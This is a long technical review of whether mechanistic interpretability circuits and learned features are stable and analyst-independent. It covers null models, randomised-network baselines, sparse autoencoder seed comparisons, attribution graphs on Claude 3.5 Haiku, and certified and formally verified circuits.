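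Large random circuits are a less demanding comparison than they sound, because even a circuit that keeps most edges can easily miss one that matters. If a behaviour needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 0.9, it keeps all 100 only 0.003 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues found that a random circuit was roughly as likely to be as faithful as the published circuit as it was to contain that circuit, which one would expect if the published edges are the ones that matter.

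Whether ablating a circuit did more damage than chance depended on which random edges it was compared with. For all four circuits from trained models, ablating the published circuit did significantly more damage than ablating random edges from outside it. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, this was not always true. For the two GPT-2 circuits, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the ablation used corrupted values, but not when it used zeros. The researchers concluded that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

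### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods have the same weakness. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers. They then gave it 300 film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several were nominally significant. If an analyst runs 600 such tests at the 5 percent level, about 30 will look significant by chance. A standard correction for multiple testing would remove these,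 but it doesn't help when a random network does contain usable information about whether a review is positive.

For such cases, the paper proposes running the whole method on randomised networks as well. The analyst chooses a statistic T, such as a circuit's faithfulness, calculates it for the real network, and then calculates it for B randomised ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

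If three of 100 randomised networks match or beat the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p with B randomised networks is 1/(B + 1), so at least 20 are needed to get below 0.05.

The researchers tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of a review did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. Much of this information is already in the vectors for individual words, and enough of it survives random layers for a probe to find.

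In a third experiment, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. This time, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors, so that they could separate the layers' contribution from that of the word vectors, which a fully randomised network would not have allowed. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location (R² ≈ 0.45), and the output of the last random layer explained about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so its layers had added information about location.

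A probe only shows that information is present, not that the model uses it, so these experiments are indirect evidence about circuits. The paper cites toy-network research by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, whose methods also found explanations in random networks.

The test is also hard to apply to circuits in language models. A fully randomised GPT-2 doesn't systematically favour "Mary" over "John", so its logit difference is close to zero, and a faithfulness score that divides by that difference becomes erratic. Even a better score would still compare a model that does the task with one that doesn't. The paper lists milder alternatives, including randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained snapshot of the model. A snapshot that already does the task a little might be a stricter baseline, but it might also contain an early version of the same circuit.

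### Dividing neural networks into modules

Filan and colleagues (2021) applied community detection directly to neural networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treated neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and divided networks without attention heads into 12 groups. They scored each division by its n-cut, which is low when little of the weight attached to a group leads out of it. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and divided the shuffled networks in the same way, so they searched for a good division in both the original and shuffled networks.

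An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and 320 shuffles on image classifiers with many of their weights removed. All the networks trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. So did two thirds of those trained on handwritten digits, but only 1 of the 10 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Five of those 10 were less clustered than all their shuffles. Even the networks that were more clustered than their shuffles were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

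The shuffles keep each layer's weights but not the total weight attached to each neuron. A trained network could therefore differ from the shuffled ones partly because a few of its neurons have unusually strong connections. The n-cut also measures only how neurons are connected, and a group of closely linked neurons need not carry out any behaviour.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for groups of components that serve a function in three related language models of about 7 billion parameters. The components were weight matrices, such as the one that produces the queries in a layer. They had ChatGPT identify the skills, such as planning or working memory, that each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets required. Then they pruned each model separately for each dataset to see which matrices the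 model depended on for that dataset. They gave two matrices a strong link if both were important for the same skills, and used the Louvain method to divide the resulting network into communities.

The mix of skills differed significantly between communities (p < 0.05) in all three models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the links between matrices already measured shared skills. Dividing a network by those links tends to produce communities with different skills even if the original differences were noise. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled skill labels would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

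Bhandari and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They fine-tuned only the matrices in the community associated with a set of skills, and compared this with fine-tuning a random set of the same size. The community's weights changed more than the random set's, but accuracy was not clearly better. Fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. So skills are distributed across the communities differently from what a null model predicts, but the test did not show that the communities are more useful than random groups for learning those skills.

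### A declaration for every graph claim

A reader can only judge a comparison like this if the researchers state what they compared. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) proposes that every claim about a transformer's graph should come with a "graph contract" that declares:

- which components are the nodes;
- how measured effects become edges, including the treatment of negative effects, direction and thresholds;
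- which prompts define the graph;
- which null model the analyst used;
- which behaviour the graph should predict.

In its worked example, the nodes are attention heads and the edges are patching effects. The analyst fixes the number of edges before measuring any pattern in them. The null graphs keep the order of the layers, the density of edges between each pair of layers, and the type of prompt. The claim fails if the pattern is no stronger than in the null graphs, or if it predicts patching results on new prompts no better than a simple count of components.

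The paper reports no experiments, so we don't yet know whether any such pattern would pass. A contract also doesn't guarantee good choices. But it would have made disagreements between published circuits easier to trace, because many come from differences in nodes, ablations or thresholds. Stating in advance what would count as failure also makes it harder to switch to a more convenient null after seeing the results.

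### Null models that are too easy to beat

The contract borrows its methods from network neuroscience, where researchers have used null models for years and still made mistakes. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* attributes these mistakes to "strawman" models, which leave out facts the field already knows. A supposedly new finding that merely restates one of those facts will almost always pass a test against a strawman model. The paper calls this circular analysis and recommends "benchmark" models, which include the known facts.

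Its example is an artificial brain network with two known features: some regions form clusters, and some have many more connections than others. The proposed discovery is a "controllable core", a group of regions that need little stimulation to become active. The network scores 3.02 for this core. Random networks that keep each region's number of connections but not the clusters have a median score of 2.72, so the core looks significant (p < 0.01). Random networks that keep both features have a median of 3.00, and the significance disappears (p = 0.36) because the core follows from the two known features. In a sample of recent studies from ten journals, 56 percent contained at least one circular analysis of this kind.

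This criticism also applies to *A Path Already Walked*. One of the tests it lists as most directly transferable looks for a "rich club", a set of highly connected nodes that are also connected to one another. The paper recommends a null model that preserves each node's number of edges. But according to *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, rich clubs in the brain are by-products of clusters and highly connected regions, and a null model without the clusters is a strawman. An analyst could therefore follow the contract exactly and still get a circular result.

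One useful benchmark for a circuit is the circuit for a different task. Ablating Li and Subramani's EAP-IG component circuits did far more damage than ablating random parts, but hardly more than ablating the circuits for other tasks, so most of their apparent specificity disappears in the second comparison. Random parts are a weak baseline for testing whether a circuit is specific to addition, because researchers already know that some components matter for almost every task.

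Even a good null model does not explain why a pattern exists. *A Big World Inside Small-World Networks* points out that a biological network can be more modular than its rewired versions because of how it grew, for instance through gene duplication, rather than because modules are useful. Similarly, a cluster of heads that the null model does not account for could be a side effect of training.

### Two circuits that both beat the null

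A significant result is evidence only against the kind of chance that the null model describes. If a circuit is more faithful than random circuits of the same size, its size alone does not explain its faithfulness. If the same search does worse on randomised networks, the flexibility of the search does not fully explain it either. Neither result rules out a second circuit that would pass the same test.

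*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and an OR gate outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Ablating a component sets it to 0. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are therefore each as faithful as the circuit with both, and researchers can't choose between A and B by collecting more data or preferring the smallest circuit.

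Setting one component to 1 while X is 0 does separate them. If A is set to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0 because it does not include A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both components predicts every result. The analyst could design this experiment because the two pathways were known in advance. In a large model, where one pathway may take over from another only on certain prompts, finding the right interventions is still an open problem.

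## Whether learned features give units that do not depend on the analyst

Some of the disagreement between circuits may come from the parts analysts use to build them. An MLP block contributes to many unrelated tasks, and a single neuron often does too, so a circuit made of such parts includes much computation that is irrelevant to the task being studied. If a model has its own set of basic concepts and researchers could recover them, they could use those concepts as nodes. Redundant paths could still leave several equally good circuits, but they would all be parts of the same graph.

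### Features and dictionaries

Researchers usually explain neurons with mixed functions by superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap does little harm if only a few concepts are active at once.

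A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions. Its encoder converts an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, S(f) is a penalty that grows as features become more active, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In a variant called a TopK SAE, only the k most active features keep their values, so k replaces the penalty. The features together form a dictionary. The analyst chooses its size, its sparsity (through λ or k) and the random seed for the starting weights.

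A transcoder has a similar design, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features can stand in for the block's computation.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. The reconstruction error should fall if the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and rise if it duplicates an existing feature, because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice.

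Small dictionaries of learned features are incomplete, because larger ones contain features they lack. As a rule of thumb, a feature in a larger dictionary counts as new if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary (43 percent) were missing from the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

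Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they also split and combine features that smaller ones already have. In earlier research, one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues illustrate combining with a model that represents three colours and three shapes, each as a direction of length 1, with the colours at right angles to the shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, represents a blue square with two features, each with an activation of 1, so a penalty equal to the sum of the activations is 2. A dictionary with a feature for each of the nine combinations uses only one, with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the nine-feature dictionary has the lower loss, even though the model has only six concepts.

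Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them per direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that read the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

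The parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdown is loose. Someone also had to choose the meta-SAE's dictionary size, and nothing guarantees that its features are atomic. Dictionary size sets the level of detail, as the resolution setting does in modularity, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits their task. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds that SAE features can be redundant and can have multiple hidden meanings.

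### Dictionaries from different seeds

A pluralist can accept dictionaries of different sizes as descriptions at different levels, but differences between dictionaries trained with different random seeds are harder to accept, since nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed. Because the numbering of features is arbitrary, they paired the features of two dictionaries one-to-one so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP block in Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their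 features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore miss interpretable features.

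The more features a circuit has, the less likely all of them are to have close counterparts in a second dictionary. Suppose a circuit has ten features, each with an independent 42 percent chance of a close counterpart. An analyst using the second dictionary would find counterparts for about four of the ten on average, and for all ten only about once in 6,000 tries. Real circuits may carry over better if they rely on common features.

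Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They pair features in a similar way, using only the decoder directions, and report the average similarity of the pairs. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, this reached about 0.80 between runs. It was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common. Pairs with similar directions also had similar meanings, according to a language model that compared their descriptions.

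The figures of 0.80 and 42 percent conflict less than they seem to. With an average similarity of 0.80, every pair counts as shared if all have that similarity, but only a third count if that third match perfectly and the rest fall just under 0.7. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 shows what is possible rather than what a typical dictionary achieves. Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent.

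A model could have true features even if separate SAE training runs produce inconsistent dictionaries. Song and colleagues made artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs that had room for 160. Each SAE recovered the known features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between separate runs was only 0.77. Because of the spare capacity, several learned features could match one true feature well, and different runs learned different ones.

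They also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of exactly k features, and no two different combinations of k features give the same vector. Two dictionaries that reconstruct the right data perfectly must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. The catch is in "the right data". With d features in the dictionary, the theorem they adapt guarantees this for a particular set of

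k × (number of ways to choose k features from d)²

examples. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 940,800. For 16,384 features with 32 active, it is about 10²⁰⁰, and they trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples can be enough in practice, since TopK SAEs recovered 16 artificial features almost perfectly from 50,000. But the theorem gives little assurance about a real model, where reconstruction is never perfect either.

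Agreement between runs also does not show that features are basic, because if the penalty rewards a "blue square" feature, every seed may learn one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good functional behaviour in an SAE does not guarantee reproducible features.

Li and Subramani tested whether features make better circuits by repeating their comparison of components and neurons in Gemma-2-2B with SAE features as nodes. Feature circuits were only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt than neuron circuits, and far less consistent than component circuits. They were about as specific to their task as neuron circuits, with a specificity gap of 28.3 percent of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7 percent for neurons. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary because it comes from one model and one family of SAEs, but it doesn't suggest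 that features remove the trade-off between consistency and specificity.

### How an attribution graph works

The best-known circuits made of learned features are attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token:

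1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They swap the model's MLP blocks for the transcoder, which gives a replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of fairly hard prompts.
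3. For the prompt under study, they add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output now matches the original exactly, but only on this prompt.
4. They calculate the edges. An edge's strength is the activation of the feature it comes from, multiplied by a weight.
5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
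6. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

If attention is held fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature receives 2 × 0.5 from one feature, 3 × −0.2 from another and 0.4 from an error node, its total input is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Nobody can interpret the 0.4, because error nodes have no inputs of their own.

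To prune, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the table of rescaled edges, the influence of one node on another along all possible paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct edges, A² paths with two edges, and so on. A path whose two edges have sizes 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains.

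### Which steps can change the graph

Ameisen and colleagues describe these cut-offs as arbitrary. They give figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. A lower cut-off only removes nodes, so the smallest graph lies entirely inside the largest. Their Jaccard index is only 27/236, or 0.11, though both describe the same computation using the same transcoder. They differ less seriously than two unrelated circuits would, because both contain the most influential nodes.

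Later researchers have adopted the default cut-offs. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in image generators, used the same 80 and 98 percent. Pruning hardly changed the median share of a target feature's activation that the graphs left unexplained, which went from 20 to 24 percent in one image generator and from 43 to 41 percent in another. This is reassuring about pruning, but it doesn't show that a different cut-off would lead a reader to the same account of the mechanism. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has an additional cut-off, since it traces only the 7,500 most influential features to begin with.

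*CIRCUS* (2026) measures the effect of the cut-offs edge by edge. It prunes one graph with B different settings and gives each edge the score

s = (number of settings that keep the edge) / B

An edge that survives 20 of 25 settings scores 0.8. The score covers only the settings the analyst tried and the edges in a single transcoder's graph, so an edge could score 1 and still be missing from the graph of a transcoder trained with another seed.

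The circuit also depends on the type of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones, which write to a single layer, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, this chain collapsed into features in the first layer. The average path from input to output was 3.7 steps in the ordinary graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide steps the model really takes, such as Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other.

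Grouping features is the step that most openly depends on judgement. In one graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the mistake only because they could check every two-digit addition problem, and few other tasks allow such a complete check.

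Finally, the method leaves out how the model decides where to attend. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, the attribution graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier and that the model then predicted it. An analyst who used only these graphs would miss the induction heads.

### Tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it there. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital were largely unaffected. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from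 a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the Texas group has a causal role. The researchers fixed the groups and labels before running the tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. A model that had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair would not be expected to output "Sacramento". However, the graph also shows a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

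Some of the other confirmations are weaker. The intervention holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. The researchers consider changes in the model's final output the most important evidence, because this circularity doesn't affect those changes. But they often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, and they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

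Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they became less similar with every layer after that. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, though they reconstructed activations better.

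Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, they found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. For each of the other poems, either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or Haiku had not planned one, and the graph alone doesn't show which.

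The swap from Texas to California doesn't show whether the nodes depend on the analyst. A transcoder trained with another seed might divide "Texas" among different features, and a researcher might still be able to group them so that they pass the same test. Only the group would then be stable across transcoders. Testing this would require a second transcoder and a grouping rule fixed in advance, because a researcher who knows the first graph could easily group the new features to match it.

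### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition splits a network's own weights into components, which avoids the need for a replacement model. Braun and colleagues, and later Bushnaq and colleagues, proposed versions of it in 2025. They look for components that add up to the original weights, with the network needing only a few of them for any one input. If the split is exact, there are no error nodes, and every component is a piece of the real network.

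However, a layer can be split in more than one way into components that add up correctly. For example, a layer that copies two numbers, a and b, can be split into a component that copies a and another that copies b. It can also be split into a component that sends the average of a and b to both outputs and a component that adds half of a − b to the first output and subtracts it from the second. The first split needs fewer components per input if a and b are rarely active together. The second needs fewer if they are usually equal, because the difference is then zero. The best split therefore depends on the data as well as the weights. The analyst still has to choose how strongly to favour using few components and how many to allow.

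Weight components and learned features are different kinds of object, but researchers could check whether they are active on the same prompts and whether removing a component has the same effect as removing the matching feature. Agreement would be strong evidence for both, since the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues list parameter decomposition among approaches with early success in small-scale settings, so there is little basis for comparing its components with the features of a large language model.

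### The evidence from larger models

There is less evidence on stability for larger models. The largest model in Paulo and Belrose's seed comparisons has 8 billion parameters, and Li and Subramani tested feature circuits in a model with about 2 billion. The Haiku experiments test whether predictions made from a graph are correct, which they can be even if a second transcoder would give a different graph.

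Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. The splitting that Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2 small therefore also seems to occur in a production model, where it makes the same mechanism harder to recognise in two prompts.

Outside researchers can repeat some of this work. Anthropic has released circuit-tracing tools that run on small open models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications by researchers from five organisations. Comparing seeds on larger models is limited mainly by compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,800 hours on one H100 data-centre chip, so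 ten seeds would take about 38,000 hours. Results from small models are a poor substitute because developers of large transcoders increase both dictionary size and training length, which had opposite effects in Pythia. Larger dictionaries agreed less from seed to seed, while longer training made them agree more.

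## Whether a stable circuit can be obtained by design

Better methods should remove instability caused by noisy searches, but not instability caused by a model having several equally good circuits. Researchers have proposed several remedies for instability, and each can be used to test which explanation is right.

### Voting over random subsets

*Certified Circuits* adds a vote to any existing search:

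1. The analyst starts with a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and deletes each one at random with probability p.
2. The analyst runs the search on the remaining examples and notes which parts it returns.
3. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times with new random deletions and counts how often each part appears.
4. A part is in the circuit if its true share of the votes is, with high confidence, above a threshold τ, such as 95 percent. It is out if the share of votes against it is above τ. Otherwise it is undecided, and the circuit omits it.

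The method also promises that the result will survive up to r edits to the examples, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one. The edited examples all drop out of a run with probability pʳ, and the edits make no difference to that run. A part's share of the votes can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.17, so the promise covers one edit.

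The paper's theorem states that the decision about each certified part stays the same, but the proof shows only that the majority vote can't flip. In this example, one edit could lower a part's share of the votes from 96 to 56 percent. Most votes would still favour the part, but it would become undecided and drop out of the circuit.

For GPT-2 small, the paper reports guarantees against as many as 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. These used a deletion rate of 99 percent, so a run kept one prompt on average. By the procedure as described, about 37 percent of runs would keep none, so an edge could get 95 percent of the votes only if the search also returned it for an empty set. This makes the largest guarantees hard to interpret. The guarantee for the indirect object task is easier to interpret, because its runs kept about five prompts each. That circuit needed 12.9 percent of the model's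 edges to answer every prompt correctly, compared with 30 percent for EAP-IG alone.

The results for images look more impressive, but the certified circuits outperform the full model by too much to be faithful copies of it. In the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits averaged 95 percent accuracy with 34 percent of the candidate units, while the ordinary search peaked at 83 percent accuracy with 70 percent of the units. The full model scored only 78 percent. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full model scored 7 percent and the certified circuits scored 94 percent. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100 percent on the crocodile test. Some of the gain may come from removing misleading cues, as the paper argues. For instance, units that the vote left out of the "digital watch" circuit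 often responded to hands and wrists.

The overlap of 0.97 was between repeated runs that used the same images and differed only in the random deletions. It shows that 1,000 votes give a steady count, but new images might still give a different circuit.

The share of undecided parts is more informative about where instability comes from. For guarantees against several edits, it rose to between 50 and 75 percent with 50 images per class but stayed below 30 percent with 500. Much of the disagreement was therefore noise from too few examples. However, this search scores each unit separately, so it would miss two interchangeable paths if the model had them.

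### Proofs over continuous inputs

A circuit that matches the model on a sample of inputs may not match it on nearby inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, addressed this with network verification, which uses software to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. They joined the full network and a candidate circuit into one network with a shared input, and the verifier tried to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. Their search for a circuit removed a part only if the verifier could still prove this bound with the part gone.

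They did this for small regions around sets of three images. For handwritten digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.01. They compared the results with an ordinary search that checked only the images themselves:

| Task | Parts in the model | Average circuit size, ordinary search | Average circuit size, with proof | Ordinary circuits that held across the region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
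| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small colour photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The proved circuits always held and were only slightly larger. The ordinary search took less than a third of a second.

Hadad and colleagues applied the same idea to ablation. They required the circuit to work for every set of values that the parts outside it could take across a region of inputs, rather than for one fixed replacement value. Only 33 to 63 percent of circuits found by replacing those parts with zeros or means passed. This requirement makes the result depend less on the replacement value, though the analyst still chooses the region and the tolerance.

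Hadad and colleagues also distinguished several meanings of "minimal". A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it, subset-minimal if removing any group of parts breaks it, and cardinally minimal if no working circuit has fewer parts. A search that removes one part at a time can miss two parts that can only be removed together. They proved that this cannot happen if adding parts never breaks a working circuit, and gave conditions under which their two kinds of proof guarantee this property.

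None of this makes a circuit unique, as the paper's toy example shows. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. One component copies x₂, two copy x₁, two compute x₁ XOR x₂, and one always gives 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which always equals x₂. The component that copies x₂ gives the right output by itself. So does any pair made up of one copy of x₁ and one x₁ XOR x₂, because the two x₁ terms cancel. These pairs are four more subset-minimal circuits, and none of them contains the component that copies x₂. All five circuits are exactly right on every possible input, so the search can return different circuits even without noise.

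Choosing the smallest circuit would settle this case, but not one where several circuits tie for smallest. The method is also far from working on language models. The largest network it was applied to has 72 parts, less than half of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Consensus and compression in network science

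Network scientists have dealt with unstable results for longer, and Fortunato and Hric (2016) describe a remedy called consensus clustering in *Community detection in networks*. An analyst divides the network into groups many times and records in a table the share of divisions that put each pair of nodes in the same group. The analyst then sets low shares to zero, treats the table as a new network, and divides that network many times, repeating the process until all the divisions agree.

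On artificial networks with known groups, the consensus is more accurate than a single run, even with modularity. Some of the variation between runs is therefore noise that averaging removes. But the procedure stops only when all the runs agree, so their final agreement is not evidence that the network had one good division. If half the original runs split the karate club by faction and half split it into leaders and followers, the consensus could be a compromise that matches neither.

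Generative models take a different approach. In a stochastic block model, every node belongs to a group, and the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. An analyst looks for the groups that make the observed network most probable. Without a penalty for complexity, the best fit puts every node in its own group. Peixoto's remedy is to minimise the description length:

total = bits to describe the groups + bits to describe the links, given the groups

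Suppose splitting one group in two adds 200 bits to the first term. The analyst keeps the split if it saves 300 bits in the second term, but rejects it if it saves only 150. A split that captures only chance fluctuations will rarely save more bits than it adds, which helps keep the method from finding modules in random networks.

The method still has a resolution limit, a size below which it cannot detect groups. In the basic version, this limit grows with √n, where n is the number of nodes. Fortunato and Hric report that it grows only with log n in a nested version, which also groups the groups. If a network grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000 nodes, the limit rises tenfold in the basic version and by 50% in the nested one.

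*Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset, 2018) compared 16 methods for finding groups in 572 real networks. Some methods found ten times as many groups as others. The paper tested how informative the groups were by hiding some of each network's links and using the groups to predict them. Block models that minimise description length did best overall, but no method was best on every network. Even these models can give different answers depending on which groupings the analyst assumes are likely beforehand. Minimising description length is thus a good defence against overfitting, but it has not led the field to a single answer.

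### A probability for each edge

A counterpart for circuits would measure how often each edge appears across many searches that vary the prompts, the starting values and the order of tests. *CIRCUS* already scores edges in this way, but only across pruning settings. The resulting figure would be the probability that such a search returns the edge, not the probability that the edge belongs to the model's one true circuit, which may not exist.

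Single-edge figures can also hide the difference between noise and redundancy. Suppose edges A and B each appear in half of the searches. If both are close to the threshold and vary independently, they should appear together in a quarter of searches. If they are interchangeable paths, every search should return exactly one:

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise near the threshold | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
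| Interchangeable paths | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With more data, the share of searches that include a noisy edge should eventually approach 0 or 100 percent, unless the edge's effect is exactly at the threshold, but edges on interchangeable paths could stay at 50 percent. A report should therefore include how often pairs of edges appear together, much as consensus clustering records how often pairs of nodes are grouped together. The searches must also vary something that affects the choice between the paths, such as the order of tests, or they will always return the same one.

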